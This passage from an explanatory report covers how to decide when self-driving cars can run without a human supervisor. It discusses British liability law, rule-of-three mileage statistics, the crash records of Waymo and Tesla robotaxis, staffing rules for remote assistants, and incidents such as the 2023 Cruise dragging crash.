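A company's records are likely to count against it if it does not act on them. McGee's 23 strikeouts helped the case against Tesla because they showed that the company had evidence of the problem. Collecting less data to avoid this risk would remove the best way of finding a dangerous supervisor before a crash. It is better to set a number of lapses at which someone must act, and to record what that person did.

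### Britain moves responsibility to the company

American courts divide responsibility among the parties after a crash, whereas Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, assigns much of it in advance. If a car that the government has authorised to drive itself runs a red light, the "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible, not the person in the driver's seat. This entity is usually the manufacturer or software developer that vouched for the car's safety.

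However, the company does not take over the driver's criminal liability for offences such as dangerous driving. Regulators can instead fine it, order it to fix the problem or compensate people, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. But the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury.

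A separate 2018 law covers compensation. When an insured car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Victims do not have to prove a design defect themselves. In the Benavides case, the dispute over a design defect has lasted more than five years and is not over.

The person must still respond to takeover requests and be fit to drive, so someone as drunk as the driver in Philadelphia would be breaking the law. But the person is not expected to catch a silent failure, which protects them from blame for missing something nobody told them to watch for.

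The Act would not have protected McGee, Riad or Vasquez, because none of their cars could safely drive without someone watching. Under British law, each of them would have been liable as an ordinary driver. The protection depends entirely on the car's authorisation, so looking away for ten seconds may be lawful in one car and an offence in another that drives almost as well.

This gives companies a reason not to seek authorisation. A company whose car rarely makes mistakes can apply and accept responsibility for those that remain, or it can keep selling the car as driver assistance and leave responsibility with its customers. The Act's ban on misleading marketing stops the company from telling customers that they needn't watch, but they may still conclude this from the car's good record.

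## Deciding when to take the supervisor out of the car

Before a company removes the supervisor, the car must be able to deal with its own failures. When it can't handle a situation, it has to bring itself to a safe stop (engineers call this a minimal risk condition), and people help only when it requests help. Without a supervisor, nobody is there to catch the problems the car doesn't recognise, so the company first needs evidence that these are rare enough to leave uncaught.

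### What a company has to show

For any given version of the software, removing an attentive operator makes the car more dangerous. Suppose a car makes one dangerous error per million miles and its operator misses 28% of these errors. If every uncorrected error causes an injury crash, the car has 0.28 injury crashes per million miles with the operator and one without. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles in the cities where it operates, so a company might still defend removing the operator. The decision depends on whether the car is safe enough alone, even if the operator prevents some crashes.

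Operators occasionally cause crashes too. In Atlanta in January 2026, a safety operator for the shuttle company May Mobility fell asleep with a hand on the wheel. The hand stopped the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

Miles driven with an operator can't show how safe the car is alone, because after a successful takeover, no one sees what the car would have done next. Engineers can estimate it by loading the recorded scene into a simulator and letting the software keep driving from the moment the operator stepped in. Suppose a prototype covers a million miles without injuring anyone, and its operators take over 400 times. If five of the 400 simulations end in an injury, the car alone would have had about five injury crashes, which is worse than the human average.

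In a replay, the simulator can only estimate how other road users would have reacted, and objects that the car's sensors never detected may be missing.

The safety case, which California now requires, brings this evidence together. Waymo says it breaks down the possible hazards, sets a standard for each, and tests every new combination of software and hardware against those standards before release. In California a company must also explain how the car reaches a safe stop and what happens if it can't. A reviewer should ask who set the standards and whether they did so before seeing the results.

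### How many miles without a death?

The most obvious test is whether the car kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but it takes an enormous distance. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-rn}$$

This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without a death, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The recent US road death rate is roughly 1.26 per 100 million vehicle miles. To show a lower rate, a company needs 3 ÷ 0.0000000126 miles without a death, or about 238 million. A hundred cars driving a combined 18,000 miles a day would take 36 years.

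The test requires 238 million miles if there are no deaths. One death raises the requirement to about 376 million miles, and a second raises it to 500 million. Even a fleet with half the average death rate has only a 22% chance of completing the first 238 million miles without a death.

Companies therefore measure more common crashes. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's human benchmarks and to the national death rate.

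| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one needed to show a lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.0126 | 238 million |

California's minimum of 50,000 miles in each testing phase is far below these figures. If a car drives 50,000 miles without injuring anyone, we can conclude only that its injury-crash rate is probably below 60 per million miles, which is 16 times the human rate.

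Using injuries as a substitute for deaths assumes that a car that is good at avoiding one is good at avoiding the other. This is plausible on city streets but less so when a company moves to faster roads. Companies can also simulate past fatal crashes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second figure is more informative, because any sober driver who obeys the speed limit should do well in the first role.

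Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The model is an argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't justify a release by a company that has yet to show its cars are any safer than human drivers.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

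| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts the crashes it reports to NHTSA, regardless of fault. It compares them with police-reported crashes in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this analysis, covering 56.7 million miles.

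This comparison is much fairer than Tesla's for its supervised system, but it has limits:

- The human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so beating their average doesn't show that the car beats a careful driver.
- Many of them drive older cars. An insurance study covering 25 million Waymo miles partly addressed this and still found 90% fewer injury claims than for recent models.
- The benchmark does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.
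- Waymo classifies a crash as serious from the police report, and lists the severity as unknown if it can't get one. The published figures imply only about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. If Waymo had missed three more, the reduction would still be about 90%.
- The total combines years of different software, so it can't show that next month's version is safe.

An outside study reached a similar conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) analysed about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. For all reportable crashes, the reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The IIHS relied on Waymo for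 the mileage and could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish theirs.

Waymo improves least on human drivers in rear-end crashes, where it has 48% fewer crashes with injuries than they would, compared with 96% fewer at intersections. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's driverless crashes that caused an injury or deployed an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Nearly all the mistakes the reviewers attributed to Waymo involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The reviewers relied mainly on Waymo's own accounts, but a company would find it hard to disguise which vehicle hit which.

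### Deaths in crashes involving Waymo's cars

At least three people have died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo:

- In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had legally stopped in San Francisco, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Waymo's account, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, is that the car was signalling and giving way to a pedestrian. The collision threw the motorcyclist into the path of another car.
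- In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who was then thrown against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a Waymo started any of the crashes. But a fair comparison has to count them, because the human figures also include crashes involving drivers who were equally blameless.

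The first two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles, which puts the upper 95% limit at about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the national average of 1.26. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because the national rate counts a death in a two-car crash once but divides it by the miles of both cars. Waymo says it has too few miles to test deaths separately.

*Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg feature, gave the answer "We Don't Know" in its headline. That is still true for deaths, but there is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver when it comes to injuries on city streets.

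### Staged release, and going back a stage

A staged release starts in a small area with easy conditions and expands only when the results justify it. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into sections closed for construction, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reported that Waymo recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 such incidents. Freeway rides resumed in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow.

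The problem came back, and on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of them had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

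An operator is good at catching errors like these, because a closed ramp is obvious to anyone looking at it. The cars had driven more than 200 million miles, but mostly on city streets, which had done little to prepare them for freeway roadworks. A company should therefore decide separately for each type of road whether to remove the operator. It should also decide in advance what would lead it to put one back. Waymo restarted after a recall that evidently had not fixed the fault, and a period with operators aboard might have revealed this without exposing road workers to the fault.

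### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began removing the passenger-seat monitors from its Austin robotaxis on 22 January 2026. By the end of September its cars had driven nearly two million miles with nobody supervising from inside, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. Its crash figures come from Tesla's reports to NHTSA:

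| Period | Crashes |
|---|---|
| With a monitor aboard, since July 2025 | 19 |
| Without one, May to July 2026 | 9 |
| Without one, August 2026 | 9 |
| Without one, September 2026 | 6 |

In July, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counted six crashes involving the driverless cars by the end of June, so the claim depends on what "notable" means. Even if it meant that nobody was hurt, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 8 injury crashes per million miles, twice the human rate, so the distance was too short to show that the cars were safer than people.

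The newsletter's title goes too far in the other direction. The 24 driverless crashes include minor ones that most human drivers would never report. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash that put someone in hospital. If nobody was hurt in the others, the rate is about 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Waymo's human benchmark of 3.25 for Austin. This is encouraging, but two million miles can't show much about serious injuries, because a human driver would cause or suffer fewer than one on average over that distance. Tesla also withholds its accounts of most crashes.

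Tesla has since added the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi. Cybercabs were in eight crashes in their first two months of service, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that injured people happened at higher speeds in tests with a test driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Tesla still can't offer paid driverless rides in California, although Waymo can.

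### Advice from a distance, and driving from a distance

A driverless service still employs people. According to the California State Assembly's summary, California's 2026 rules cover both remote assistants, who advise the car, and remote drivers, who control it.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Valid driving licence | Licence for that type of vehicle, held for three years, with no negligent-driving points |
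| Preparation | Training and certification for the task | The same, and the company must tell the DMV when remote driving may occur |
| Control in an emergency | Must be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop | The same |
| Limit on hours | None mentioned | 11 hours of driving in a 14-hour period for heavy vehicles, none for light ones |

The DMV accepts foreign licences, so a company can base these staff abroad.

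Delay matters much more for a remote driver. The picture on the screen is slightly old when the driver sees it, and the command to brake takes time to travel back. At 25 mph, the car travels nearly 3 metres during a total delay of a quarter of a second and 11 metres during a full second, on top of the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 5 mph, it travels about 2 metres in a full second, which is a good reason to limit remote driving to very low speeds.

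Motorhead found that a remote employee was driving in five of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not go on by itself. Five is a large share given that remote driving probably accounts for a tiny part of the mileage, although it is also used in the most awkward situations the cars meet. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, and in two it disclosed the remote driver only in the written account. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its smaller rival Zoox since 2021 describes a remote driver at the controls.

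The Assembly's summary mentions no minimum ratio of staff to cars, but a company can work out a starting point. If 300 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes two minutes, five assistants will be busy on average. Ten assistants, or one for every 30 cars, would normally cope easily. But if a power cut leaves all 300 cars needing help at once, the last one will wait about an hour.

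On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a request, according to the California DMV. Neither rule limits how long a stranded car may wait for a remote assistant, so a company should plan its staffing for the worst hour of the year.

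### What a driverless car did after hitting someone

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. After stopping, it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Someone in the driver's seat would have seen the woman disappear in front of the car and would very probably have kept the car still, although human drivers sometimes misjudge collisions too. Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but here it caused further injury because the software did not account for the person under the car. A remote assistant could have prevented this only if the car had waited for an answer before moving.

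The DMV took away Cruise's driverless permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before it showed the dragging. Cruise never got the permit back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. The DMV depended on the company's recording because there was no driver to interview.

A rule that the car must never move after a collision would also be wrong. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over his foot. The car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off.

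Stopping can also endanger people in vehicles that never hit the car. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just after an entrance ramp. Two minutes and 18 seconds later, an SUV trying to get around it collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. A safety case should therefore treat the safe stop as a hazard, and test where the car stops, how long it stays there and what might be underneath it.

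### Does the attention problem move to the control room?

Some of the problem of inattention remains when the supervisor leaves the car. A remote assistant who only answers requests doesn't have to watch for rare events, so the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long monitoring, matters much less. But if the car usually proposes a sensible plan and asks the assistant to confirm it, the assistant may start approving plans without looking closely, much as drivers come to trust a car that has always braked. A company can test for this by occasionally sending assistants a simulated request with a dangerous proposal and recording how many they reject.

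A company might instead ask remote staff to watch the cars continuously and step in when something looks wrong. They would be doing the safety operator's job with a narrower view, delayed video and perhaps several cars to follow at once, so their supervision would be a poor reason to take the operator out of the car.

Removing operators also changes how many cars a single failure can affect. An operator who falls asleep puts one car at risk, while a fault in shared software or in the control room can affect every car at once. In April 2026 Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

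A control room that only responds to calls from cars will miss the errors the cars don't detect. The company can look for these errors afterwards by reviewing a random sample of trips, including those on which the car never requested help. Unlike an operator supervising a moving car, reviewers can take breaks, rewind and compare notes with a colleague.
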